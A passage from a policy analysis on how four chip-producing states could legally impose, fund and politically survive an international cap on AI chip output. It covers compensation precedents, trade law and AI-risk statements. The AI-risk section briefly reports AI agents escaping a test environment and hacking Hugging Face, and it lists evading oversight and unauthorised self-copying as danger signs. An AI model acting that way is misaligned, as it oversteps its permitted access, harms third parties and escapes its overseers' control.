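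Taiwan gave up more and got less in return. It began working on nuclear weapons in the late 1960s, and American pressure in the 1970s interrupted the work but did not end it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of the programme. The Reagan administration demanded that Taiwan shut its research reactor and dismantle its plutonium work, and Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, agreed within weeks. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for its nuclear power stations, and their defence treaty had already ended. It received no new guarantee. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan, but mainly because China was buying Russian fighters and he faced an election.

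The closure of Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme under US pressure in 1988 is the closest historical match to a demand that Taiwan accept a cap, and Taiwan acquiesced quickly. But the programme was secret and employed few people, and Taiwan had only just ended martial law, so the government could close it without asking parliament. President Lai could not shut TSMC's production lines that quietly.

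Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances", because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996 and received reactor fuel and American aid in return.

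Ukraine received the payments for its warheads more or less as agreed. Russia kept its promise to respect Ukraine's borders until 2014, when it seized Crimea, and it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain supplied weapons and money but did not fight. Taiwan would be in a similar position under a US–China cap, because the state most likely to attack it would be one of the signatories. But if the treaty left its fabs standing, Taiwan could respond to a broken promise by making more chips, whereas Ukraine had no practical way to get its warheads back.

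### Ways of paying

A buyout is the simplest form of compensation, and Krueger's plan for dismantling the chip industry relies on it. The Dutch government already buys out livestock farms to cut nitrogen pollution. In 2023 the European Commission approved schemes worth about €1.5 billion, under which farmers who take the money must promise not to start the same business elsewhere in the EU. A similar condition could stop chipmakers from taking compensation at home and building abroad.

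Buying out chip companies would cost much more than buying out farms. TSMC's operating profit is running at about $110 billion a year, so at an illustrative price of 20 times profit, buying all of it would cost $2.2 trillion. One-off payments make more sense for toolmakers' factories that a long freeze would leave without orders.

The chip states could instead take a share of the higher price created by a cap. Taiwan, for example, could charge a fee for every AI chip that left a TSMC plant. Taiwan would collect the money itself, so a later US president or Congress could not simply cut it off. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would probably have to charge similar fees, or chip designers would try to use one company's lower fee to bargain down the others.

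A fund paid for by AI users would spread the cost more widely. The Montreal Protocol has had a similar fund since 1991, though rich governments pay for it rather than the users of chemicals. It has spent more than $4 billion to help poorer countries replace ozone-depleting substances. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million over about ten years to close its production of CFCs, the main group of those substances, with each payment depending on verified cuts. This is a close precedent for paying producers to make less, and China accepted inspections in return for the money, but the sums were tiny by the standards of the chip industry.

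Guaranteed access to AI services, which Forethought wants middle powers to bargain for, would cost the United States less than other forms of compensation. But the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off access within days. The four countries would therefore want the models running in data centres on their own soil, with a legal right to keep using them during a dispute. Even then, access would help software users and manufacturers more than the engineers and builders in Hsinchu or Eindhoven who had lost work because of the cap.

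### What a year might cost

No government has published an estimate of what compensation would cost. The sum below is an illustration. It assumes that:

- the cap cuts AI chip output to 30% below today's level;
- the chip designers keep the whole price rise, which is the worst case for the chip states;
- AI chips bring in 30% of TSMC's sales, and HBM brings in 10% of South Korean chip sales;
- chipmakers save a fifth of each lost sale in materials and power;
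- South Korean firms' sales of ordinary memory fall by 11%, as in the earlier example of lines moving from HBM;
- ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest lose half their profit.

Sales and profits are at the latest yearly rates, and a euro is worth $1.15.

| State | Calculation | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $187 billion × 30% × 30% × 0.8 | $13 billion |
| South Korea, HBM | $750 billion × 10% × 30% × 0.8 | $18 billion |
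| South Korea, ordinary memory | $675 billion × 11% | $74 billion |
| Netherlands | €20 billion × 50% | $12 billion |
| Japan | $13 billion × 50% | $7 billion |
| Total | | $124 billion |

More than half of the bill comes from ordinary memory, which the cap would not limit. The other parties would surely object to paying for it, and without it the total falls to $50 billion. They would also object to using this year's prices. A year ago, SK Hynix's sales were less than a quarter of their present level, so at last year's prices the claim for ordinary memory would be under $20 billion. South Korea's claim is the largest and the one negotiators could most easily reduce.

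Taiwan would instead argue that the baseline is too low, because the table compares capped output with today's and TSMC expects to grow. If demand at today's prices would have risen by 30% a year, Taiwan's claim in the third year would be about $67 billion, five times the figure in the table. No treaty fund would pay for growth on that scale. A settlement would more likely pay for the cut from existing output and treat lost growth as the chip states' own contribution.

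### Who would pay

The cap would raise chip prices, and the extra revenue would cover between roughly half and all of the $50 billion. At 70% of Feith's figure for this year's output, the world would make about 4.8 million B300-equivalents a year. With an elasticity of 2, as in the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, the price would rise by $5,900, which would bring in $28 billion a year on that many chips. With an elasticity of 1, the rise would be about $12,900 and would bring in $62 billion.

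A fee that took this money would hurt Nvidia more than its customers. The cap fixes the number of chips, and buyers would already be paying the most they were willing to, so the designers would have to absorb the fee. Nvidia would lobby hard for a tax on AI services instead. Spread over, say, 20 million chips in use, $50 billion comes to about 29 cents per hour that each chip runs.

Governments would have to pay the rest. The House's defence bill authorises $1.15 trillion for a year of US military spending, and $50 billion is about 4% of that. The United States could afford this if its government believed it was preventing a catastrophe. But Congress approves spending year by year, and compensation for a foreign company's lost profits would be easy to cut. The chip states should insist on several years' money in advance, held by a third country or an international bank.

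Washington could also compensate its partners by asking them for less money. Under the fact sheet's terms, South Korea can owe up to $20 billion a year for its American investments. Releasing it from a year's payment would free slightly more cash than the $18 billion it would lose on HBM. The release is worth less than the full payment, because the investments may earn a return, but Congress would not have to vote for new money. For Taiwan, Washington could give away weapons it now sells. The stalled $14 billion arms package is worth about as much as Taiwan's yearly loss in the table.

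The United States promised that its chip tariffs on South Korea would be no less favourable than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Seoul could ask for the same rule on quotas and payments, so that it did not get a worse deal than Taiwan. If all four governments asked for it, though, every concession to one would go to the others, and the total cost would grow quickly.

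China would be the most awkward contributor. It would gain from a cap that slowed the growth of the American lead, so the others could fairly ask it to pay. But Beijing would want to send any money for Taiwan through its own authorities, as a payment to a province, and Taipei would refuse the money on those terms. Chinese contributions would have to go to South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, or into a fund that did not identify who paid whom.

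### A guarantee for Taiwan in a deal that needs China

Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty in which the United States promised to defend Taiwan. China is believed to have threatened to cancel Xi's September visit to Washington if Trump approved the arms package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). At the Trump-Xi summit, Xi pressed Trump to explicitly oppose Taiwanese independence, and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said afterwards that American policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). Xi has also tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

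Negotiating a cap could leave Taiwan with less protection than it has now. The more a US president feared superintelligence, the more he would concede for China's signature, and Beijing has wanted an end to US arms sales to Taiwan for decades. Trump already uses those sales as leverage over trade and Iran, and a president who thought everyone's survival depended on the deal would have a much better excuse for trading them away. Taiwan's government would therefore have reason to fear the talks even if it shared the fear of AI.

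A security promise to Taiwan has a better chance outside the treaty. When Carter recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act within about three months. China protested but kept its new relations with Washington because it wanted American help against the Soviet Union. Congress could pass a similar law alongside a chip treaty. That law could fix a schedule of arms sales and bar the president from delaying them. Beijing might tolerate it if it wanted the cap as much as it wanted American help in 1979, but nothing it has said about AI suggests that it does.

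The treaty could also protect chip plants without mentioning Taiwan's status. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. A chip treaty could forbid attacks on any declared plant, wherever it is. But this would protect TSMC's buildings rather than the island. A Taiwanese expert quoted by Wu and Lai says that Chinese exercises now focus more on blockade, and TSMC would soon have to stop work if ships could not bring in fuel and chemicals. The clause would need to cover blockades too, and Beijing, which regards Taiwan's waters as its own, would probably reject that.

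Weapons already delivered to Taiwan would be worth more than any of these clauses, because nobody could take them back. Taipei's best opening demand is therefore delivery before the first cut in output. Delivery could take years, during which China would see Taiwan arming while Chinese fabs prepared for inspection. Washington could speed up delivery by sending missiles from its own stocks, but the war with Iran has depleted them.

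## Who could lawfully order a cap, and who would fight it

Even a government that got the guarantees and money it wanted would need legal power to make its chipmakers produce less. All four states can already restrict chip exports, mostly by ministerial decision. None seems to have a law for limiting AI chip output in peacetime, so their parliaments would probably have to pass one.

All four already have legal means to limit production of ozone-depleting chemicals. After the Montreal Protocol, Japan passed a law in 1988 that requires makers of these chemicals to get a permit for the amount they produce each year. South Korea passed a similar law in 1991, and the European Community, which included the Netherlands, set its limits by regulation. Taiwan could not join the protocol, but its clean-air law lets the government restrict the manufacture of substances that international environmental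 agreements control. A chip law could use the same kind of yearly permit.

### Export quotas in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government could come close to a cap under existing law. Article 6 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) lets the Ministry of Economic Affairs suspend exports when an international agreement requires it. Article 16 lets the trade office set export quotas to carry out an agreement, but the office must auction them unless the agreement or another rule settles who gets them. Taiwan limited its textile exports with quotas until the end of 2004.

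Nearly all of Taiwan's AI chips go abroad, either directly or inside servers, so an export quota would have much the same effect as a cap on output. Suppose TSMC made 80 units a year and buyers in Taiwan wanted 2. Under an export quota of 50, TSMC would have little reason to make more than 52, unless it wanted to stockpile chips.

The ministry must submit any suspension to the legislature within a month. Under Article 7, any trade agreement that goes beyond the ministry's discretion must also go to the legislature.

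Taiwan has already used export rules to apply diplomatic pressure. In September 2025 it announced that 47 products, including chips and memory, would need approval for export to South Africa, which had downgraded and renamed Taiwan's offices there (Tseng and Thompson, *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute*, 2025). It suspended the plan within days. That November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said chip curbs were still "among the options under assessment" (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs*, 2025).

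South Korea has similar powers. Its Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict exports to carry out a treaty, and order exporters to change the quantity they ship when an agreement between governments requires it. Most Korean HBM is exported, so such an order could limit its supply.

Seoul has less power over what happens inside a factory. It can direct companies' production plans for up to five months during a shortage, as it did with face masks in 2020, but this power is meant to get scarce goods to people. Its technology protection law covers transfers abroad, and could help stop Samsung from moving its newest processes to a country outside the cap. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites an industry report that South Korea has often used this law to block transfers to China that would hurt its companies, even without a military reason.

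In a grave crisis, South Korea's president can issue economic orders with the force of law if there is no time to convene the National Assembly. Kim Young-sam did so in 1993 to end anonymous bank accounts. The Assembly must approve the order afterwards or it lapses. President Yoon was removed from office after attempting to impose martial law in December 2024, so his successors will probably be wary of using any emergency power against Samsung.

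A lasting cap would therefore need an act of South Korea's National Assembly. Article 126 of the constitution bars the state from controlling private companies' management unless a law allows it for urgent needs of defence or the economy. Article 23 requires just compensation when the state restricts property for a public purpose.

Foreign shareholders could also claim compensation. In 2024 an arbitration tribunal ordered South Korea to pay Mason, an American fund, about $32 million because the government had pushed the national pension fund to back a merger of two Samsung companies. A chip treaty could rule out such claims, but investors would lobby against that clause.

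### Keeping TSMC's quota at home

A cap in Taiwan would achieve little if TSMC responded by building more fabs in countries that had not signed the agreement. Taiwan's government has a power it could use to prevent this, though the legislature granted it for other reasons. Under Article 22 of the *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the Ministry of Economic Affairs may refuse an overseas investment that affects Taiwan's compliance with an international agreement. In serious cases, it may order a company to withdraw an existing investment.

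The Cabinet must set this article's start date separately, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*. The older version required approval only for overseas investments above NT$1.5 billion, or about $46 million (Taipei Times, 2025), and any fab costs far more than that. By September the Economics Ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026), so about five-sixths of the company's $265 billion plan for Arizona still needs Taipei's approval.

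Taiwan also limits which technology TSMC may use abroad. In December 2025, deputy science minister Lin Faa-jeng told legislators that TSMC must keep its foreign plants two generations behind its best process at home (TVBS News, *Legislator questions Taiwan’s technology export safeguards*, 2025). For example, it could take its 1.6-nanometre process abroad only after developing a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process in Taiwan. The earlier rule required a gap of one generation.

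MIRI's draft would also restrict research into new processes. If TSMC could not develop its next generation, this rule would keep its best technology in Taiwan for as long as the restriction lasted, which would help preserve the silicon shield. Washington would surely object, because TSMC plans to make three-nanometre chips at its second Arizona plant from 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* points out that this plan might already break the rule, depending on how officials count generations.

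### Japan's laws push the other way

Japan would mostly have to control who receives its tools and materials, which it can do under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The government used this act for its 2023 licence rule on chipmaking equipment. It may also require export approval to carry out a treaty.

The act is weak because companies can avoid it by moving production abroad. After Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 to ship certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Photoresist makers could likewise move production to any country that stayed outside a cap.

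A cap in Japan would have to limit production at Rapidus, TSMC's Japanese plants and the country's memory makers, but recent laws promote chip production. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government designates critical goods, including chips, and pays companies to secure the supply. Chipmakers that take the main subsidy for new fabs promise to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when chips run short. To impose a cap, the government would have to release them from that promise.

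Japan's trade ministry could not easily repeat its informal guidance of 1987, because competition law has become stricter since then. From 1953 to 1999, the Antimonopoly Act exempted "depression cartels", which let struggling industries cut production together, and a 1978 law helped shipbuilders scrap about a third of their capacity under a government plan. Neither is still in force. Japan would need a new law that openly ordered the cut, so that companies could obey without risking prosecution.

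Article 29 of the Japanese constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property for public use. Courts in Japan and Taiwan generally ask whether a measure puts a special burden on a few owners, and chipmakers could easily argue that a cap on only a handful of companies does. If they won, the state would legally owe them compensation, which a later parliament could not cut as easily as a subsidy.

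### What a Dutch minister can order

The Dutch government can restrict exports by decree under the General Customs Act. It based its 2023 licence rule for ASML's machines on Article 9 of the EU's export-control regulation, which lets member states control goods that are not on the EU's control list for reasons of public security or human rights.

The Dutch law that comes closest to regulating production is the Goods Availability Act, which the economy minister used to take control of decisions at Nexperia. Its original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets a minister forbid the holder of any goods from using them up or processing them without a written permit. Read alone, that clause might let a minister ration the mirrors ASML builds into its machines.

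But the act exists to keep goods available, and a cap would make them scarcer. Its current wording allows orders only in preparation for emergencies, as quoted in a question to the minister from a member of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The economy minister at the time, Karremans (2025), answered in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that normal production could and even had to continue under his Nexperia order. He had limited the order to one year (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

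Even that use was legally questionable. The minister described a power to block or reverse company decisions, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the act's provisions do not explain it. A court would very likely reject an order telling ASML to build fewer machines. Still, the Nexperia case shows how fast a Dutch minister can move against a chip company. The minister acted without a vote in parliament and announced nothing for almost two weeks.

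Other Dutch emergency laws are also written for times when the country needs more goods. *Bevoegdhedenschema schaarste algemeen* (ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025) lists the government's powers during shortages, which include seizing goods, banning hoarding and ordering companies to produce. Some of these provisions have never entered into force. None of the listed powers lets the government stop production because the product is dangerous.

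A Dutch cap would therefore need an ordinary law, and the compensation the state owed might depend on how much notice the law gave. In 2012 parliament voted to end mink farming from 2024, and farmers sued because the state did not pay them in full. The Supreme Court sided with the state in 2016, and the long transition was an important reason. The state might owe ASML little if parliament gave the company ten years' notice, but it would owe far more if the law took effect within months.

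### Why The Hague may be unable to agree alone

Under the EU treaties, only the EU can make trade policy, including policy on exports. In a 1995 case about a German company's planned sale of an industrial furnace to Libya, the EU's Court of Justice held that export controls adopted for security reasons are still trade policy, although member states may apply national controls where EU law permits. The Netherlands therefore could not by itself make the promise that MIRI's draft treaty would require, that ASML would sell only to treaty members.

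It is less clear who could agree to limit the number of machines ASML builds. Each EU member state is responsible for its own national security, but a limit would also affect fabs elsewhere in the EU, such as Intel's in Ireland. The European Commission would very probably insist on a role, and so would Germany, because the German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors.

The most likely result is a treaty that both the EU and its members sign, like the Montreal Protocol. The EU could approve most of the trade parts with the votes of 15 of its 27 governments, if they represented 65% of its population. The rest would need approval from every national parliament, which can take years. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and some parliaments had still not ratified the agreement almost a decade later. Most of it has applied provisionally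 since 2017, so a cap could also start before every country had ratified the treaty.

A Dutch government that wanted to act quickly might do what it did in 2023, when it reached an unpublished understanding with Washington and then issued a national rule. It could license the export of only, say, 40 EUV machines a year on public security grounds. ASML sells nearly all its EUV machines outside the EU, so the licences would work as a cap. ASML would have a fair chance of overturning the rule in court, because the government would have to show that sending a machine to a fab in a friendly country like South Korea threatened Dutch security.

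From 1980 to 1988, the European Commission capped steel output by setting quarterly production quotas for companies and fining those that exceeded them. Many steel companies wanted relief from falling prices during a slump, and the treaty that allowed the quotas expired in 2002. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can instead make subsidised fabs put urgent orders first during a shortage.

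### How other agreements have bound Taiwan

Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and most treaties are closed to it. Governments have worked around this in several ways, which differ mainly in whether Taiwan gets a vote.

Taiwan is a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which admits any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, even if it is not a state. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", and has the same rights and duties as other members.

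The nuclear inspections that MIRI's drafters take as their model gave Taiwan duties but no rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency expelled Taiwan after the UN vote but has kept inspecting its reactors for more than fifty years. Taiwan has also followed the rules of export-control groups that it cannot join. According to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, it belongs to none of the four main groups but bases its control list on theirs.

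The closest case to an output cap comes from fishing. In 2005 the international commission for Atlantic tuna, of which Taiwan was not a full member, cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna quota by about 70% because Taiwanese boats had been misreporting their catches. Taiwan complied, and its government paid owners to scrap more than 150 large boats. Taiwan faced possible trade sanctions, so it was giving in more than agreeing, and tuna matters far less to it than chips. But the case shows that Taiwan's government can enforce a production limit set by a foreign body and pay for the losses.

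Taiwan could bind itself to a chip cap quickly. Article 7 of its Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry authorise a private body to sign trade agreements for the government, and Taipei and Washington already deal with each other through nominally private offices. Taiwan's negotiators should insist on joining as a customs territory, as Taiwan did at the WTO, because a limit on fabs applies to a territory whether or not other governments recognise it as a state. Beijing accepted that arrangement for trade in 2001. Since 2017, however, it has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly, where Taiwan had only been an observer, so it would probably resist giving Taiwan a vote on chips.

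### Export quotas at the WTO

Export quotas would be the easiest cap to order under Taiwanese and Korean law but the hardest to defend at the WTO. They break Article XI of the GATT, which the WTO now administers, as a 1988 ruling found Japan's chip measures did. A production limit that treated chips for domestic and foreign buyers alike would be safer, because that ruling covered only exports. A ban on selling chipmaking tools to countries outside the agreement would break Article XI whether the cap limited exports or production.

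Governments could plead the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT, which covers steps that a government considers necessary for its essential security during a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence for steel tariffs because it found no sufficiently serious emergency. Danger from a technology is not obviously an emergency between states, although a crisis between Washington and Beijing over AI might count.

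Two other routes would be more secure. Article XXI also protects measures taken under the UN Charter to keep the peace, so a Security Council resolution would settle the question if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. WTO members could instead grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme that bars trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. Members normally approve waivers by consensus, so a single large buyer of AI chips, such as India, could hold one up.

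Breaking WTO rules might have few consequences. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. A reluctant minister could probably cite WTO law as a respectable reason to refuse a cap, but the law would not stop a government that wanted one.

### Companies that usually get their way

Chip companies have a good record of persuading all four governments. In January 2024 ASML's chief executive warned that limits on foreign students and workers could push the company to expand abroad. By the end of March the Dutch government had put together €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven.

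In December 2022 South Korea's National Assembly set a tax credit of 8% for large chipmakers' investments. The industry complained, and President Yoon told his finance ministry to reconsider. By March 2023 the Assembly had raised the credit to 15%.

In 2017 TSMC was considering the United States for its three-nanometre fab, partly because it worried about land and electricity in Taiwan. Taiwanese ministers promised to solve those problems, and in September the company chose Tainan. Since 2023, Article 10-2 of Taiwan's *Industrial Innovation Statute* has also let companies with a key position in the international supply chain, most obviously TSMC, deduct 25% of their advanced research spending from their tax bills.

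Influence in Japan has depended more on individuals. Tetsuro Higashi, who used to run Tokyo Electron, brought IBM's offer of two-nanometre technology to the government. He chaired the trade ministry's panel on chip strategy and then became chairman of Rapidus.

All these companies were asking for help to grow, which politicians were glad to give. A company fighting a treaty that its president thought necessary for survival would have a harder task. But it would still know best what its fabs can do, and lawmakers would have to rely on that information when they set its quota.

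### Shareholders and workers

Governments also own part of the industry. Taiwan's National Development Fund holds about 6.4% of TSMC and has a seat on its board. The fund's 1.65 billion shares bring in about NT$40 billion ($1.2 billion) a year at a quarterly dividend of NT$6 a share. South Korea's National Pension Service is among the largest shareholders of Samsung and SK Hynix, and more than 4 million people own Samsung shares directly. Lee promised in his campaign to lift South Korea's main share index to 5,000 points, so he would find it awkward to sign a treaty that lowered it.

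Ownership could also make a cap easier. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main photoresist makers, in 2024. The fund could limit JSR's sales without a new law, but the other photoresist makers would take its customers unless a law limited their sales too.

SK Hynix's workers may have the most to lose. Under a 2025 agreement with its unions, the company pays a tenth of its operating profit to staff as bonuses. At the latest quarterly rate, that would be about 33 trillion won a year, or more than 900 million won (about $700,000) each if shared equally among its roughly 35,000 employees in South Korea. At last year's profits, each share would be about $95,000. A cap that ended the memory shortage could cost a typical engineer more than a decade of ordinary pay, but the unions might support a cap that counted HBM and kept its price high.

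Korean unions have beaten the chipmakers in parliament before. The companies wanted research staff exempted from the 52-hour limit on the work week, and the unions objected. The Assembly left the exemption out of the special law for the chip industry that it passed in early 2026.

### Votes and elections

| State | The government's votes | Next national vote |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature | Presidency and legislature, January 2028 |
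| South Korea | The president's party holds a majority | National Assembly, April 2028 |
| Japan | The ruling party won two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026 | Upper house, summer 2028 |
| Netherlands | The coalition won 66 of 150 lower-house seats in 2025 | Senate, May 2027 |

Takaichi could pass a cap most easily. Japan's lower house has the final word on treaties, and her two-thirds majority there would also let her override the upper house on ordinary laws. Lee has the votes in South Korea too, though members from the south-west would be voting against new fabs in their own region.

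Taiwan's legislature is the hardest to predict. If Beijing had signed the treaty, the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, might welcome it because it wants better relations with China, while President Lai's party would distrust it. In the debate that TVBS News reported, a legislator from the smaller opposition party criticized the government, asking whether officials were doing enough to keep TSMC's core research in Taiwan. If a cap came to a vote, both opposition parties could accuse Lai of giving away the country's main industry, whatever they thought of Beijing.

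The Dutch cabinet would need opposition votes in both houses. It might find them more easily than one would expect from its number of seats, because Dutch parties are used to negotiating over each law. But several of the parties it would have to ask have members from the Eindhoven region, who might oppose a cap.

Governments would also have an electoral reason to delay. A treaty signed in mid-2027 would reach legislators in Taipei and Seoul a few months before they faced election, when shareholders and chip workers would have the most influence over them. A government that wanted ratification would do better to sign soon after the 2028 elections, leaving at least three years before the next legislative elections in either place.

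## What the four governments say about AI risk

A government that believed advanced AI might escape human control could more easily ask its voters to accept a cap. Three of the four have signed statements about that danger, and all four have laws that mention AI safety. None seems to have linked the danger to the number of chips its companies make. South Korea and Taiwan dismissed the idea of slowing down when American AI companies raised it in September 2026.

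### What they have signed

In November 2023, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developers reduced them. The warning signs they listed included a model's ability to evade human oversight or copy itself without permission. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists all three governments as signatories. The signatories planned to propose the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit ended without any.

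Samsung was also one of 16 companies that pledged in Seoul to publish their plans for managing the risks of their most powerful models (The Washington Times, 2024). The companies promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That is a stronger commitment than any of the governments has made, but it covers Samsung's AI models, which earn very little compared with its memory chips.

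In September 2026 Dutch Prime Minister Jetten signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the leaders of about 20 other countries and the European Commission. The call came two months after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release. They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI passed agreed capability thresholds. This is the closest any of the four governments has come to supporting the kind of body that a cap would need, but nothing in the call would slow AI development or reduce ASML's orders.

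On 9 November, Jetten's government also signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which names "loss of control" as a risk that governments and companies should learn to evaluate. The companies that signed include Mistral, the French AI developer in which ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Japan's government did not sign.

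| Statement | Netherlands | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Through the European Commission | Founding member | Founding member | Absent |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Absent |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Absent |

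Taiwan's absence is weak evidence of its views, because organisers rarely invite it. Japan's and South Korea's absences are stronger evidence. Australia and Singapore signed the September call, so being a close American partner in the region did not rule out signing. Both texts remain open for signature.

The Netherlands has also led on military AI. It held the first summit on the subject in The Hague in 2023 and co-hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, where about 60 countries backed a non-binding text and China declined (Forces News' *China opts out as 60 countries agree on the responsible military use*). At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a text, including the Netherlands and South Korea. These texts are about keeping humans responsible for how armies use AI, which is a separate problem from an AI system that nobody can control.

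### Laws that regulate models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce its risks and be able to respond to safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to collect any fines for at least a year.

The EU's AI Act, which applies in the Netherlands, is stricter than South Korea's law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates, so it would meet the European threshold but not the Korean one. Developers must test such models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, or risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

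Dutch politicians had a reason to want rules for AI that was unrelated to superintelligence. The tax authority had used a risk-scoring system that helped to label thousands of parents as benefit cheats, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. ASML has been less enthusiastic about regulation. In July 2025 its chief executive joined more than 40 others in asking the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years.

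Japan's 2025 AI law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy. It lets the government investigate abuses and advise companies, but has no penalties. The stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Chatham House describes Japan's strategy as hedging, because the country relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies while paying for its own Japanese-language models.

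Taiwan published its AI Basic Act on 14 January 2026. The act lists seven principles, including human autonomy and safety, and leaves the detailed rules for later. Su Chen-kang, a deputy head of the National Science and Technology Council, said the government would take two years to build systems for managing risk, according to *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026).

All of these laws deal with models and their uses, so a minister who took the danger seriously could conclude that testing was the right response and a cap on chips was unnecessary. MIRI's drafters would not accept testing as a substitute, because they think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

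### Growth budgets and safety institutes

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024. South Korea's opened that November, a few days after the two countries helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The Netherlands had no institute when the network began and works through the European Commission. Taiwan has run a centre for evaluating AI products since December 2023.

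These bodies are tiny compared with what the governments spend on growth. South Korea's 2026 budget proposal set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times as much as the year before. The country's safety institute planned to start with around 30 staff. If each employee cost 300 million won a year, an illustrative figure, the institute would cost 9 billion won, or less than 0.1% of the AI budget.

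Japan's institute was about the same size at the end of 2025, and the government wants to expand it to around 200 people, the size of Britain's. If each person cost 20 million yen a year, an illustrative figure, the staff would cost 4 billion yen a year. The state has given Rapidus 2.6 trillion yen, 650 times that annual cost.

The Dutch and Taiwanese figures are harder to compare. A planned AI computing centre in Groningen will cost about €200 million, most of it Dutch public money, on top of the €2.5 billion for the region around ASML. Taiwan's government hopes that its ten AI infrastructure projects will generate NT$15 trillion by 2040.

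Safety research is cheap because it needs no fabs and few data centres, so the gap does not prove that ministers think the danger is small. But it does mean that they have sacrificed hardly anything for safety.

### How they answered the calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed (AFPBB News, *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意*, 2026).

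South Korea answered four days later. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister in charge of science, wrote that the country had no room to slow AI now, as inews24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026) reported. He accepted that powerful AI brought risks that were hard to predict, but he thought a country without it would fall behind in industry and security. He also thought slowing down meant something different for a leading country than for one trying to catch up. He proposed "speed responsibility", meaning developing AI fast and improving safeguards just as fast.

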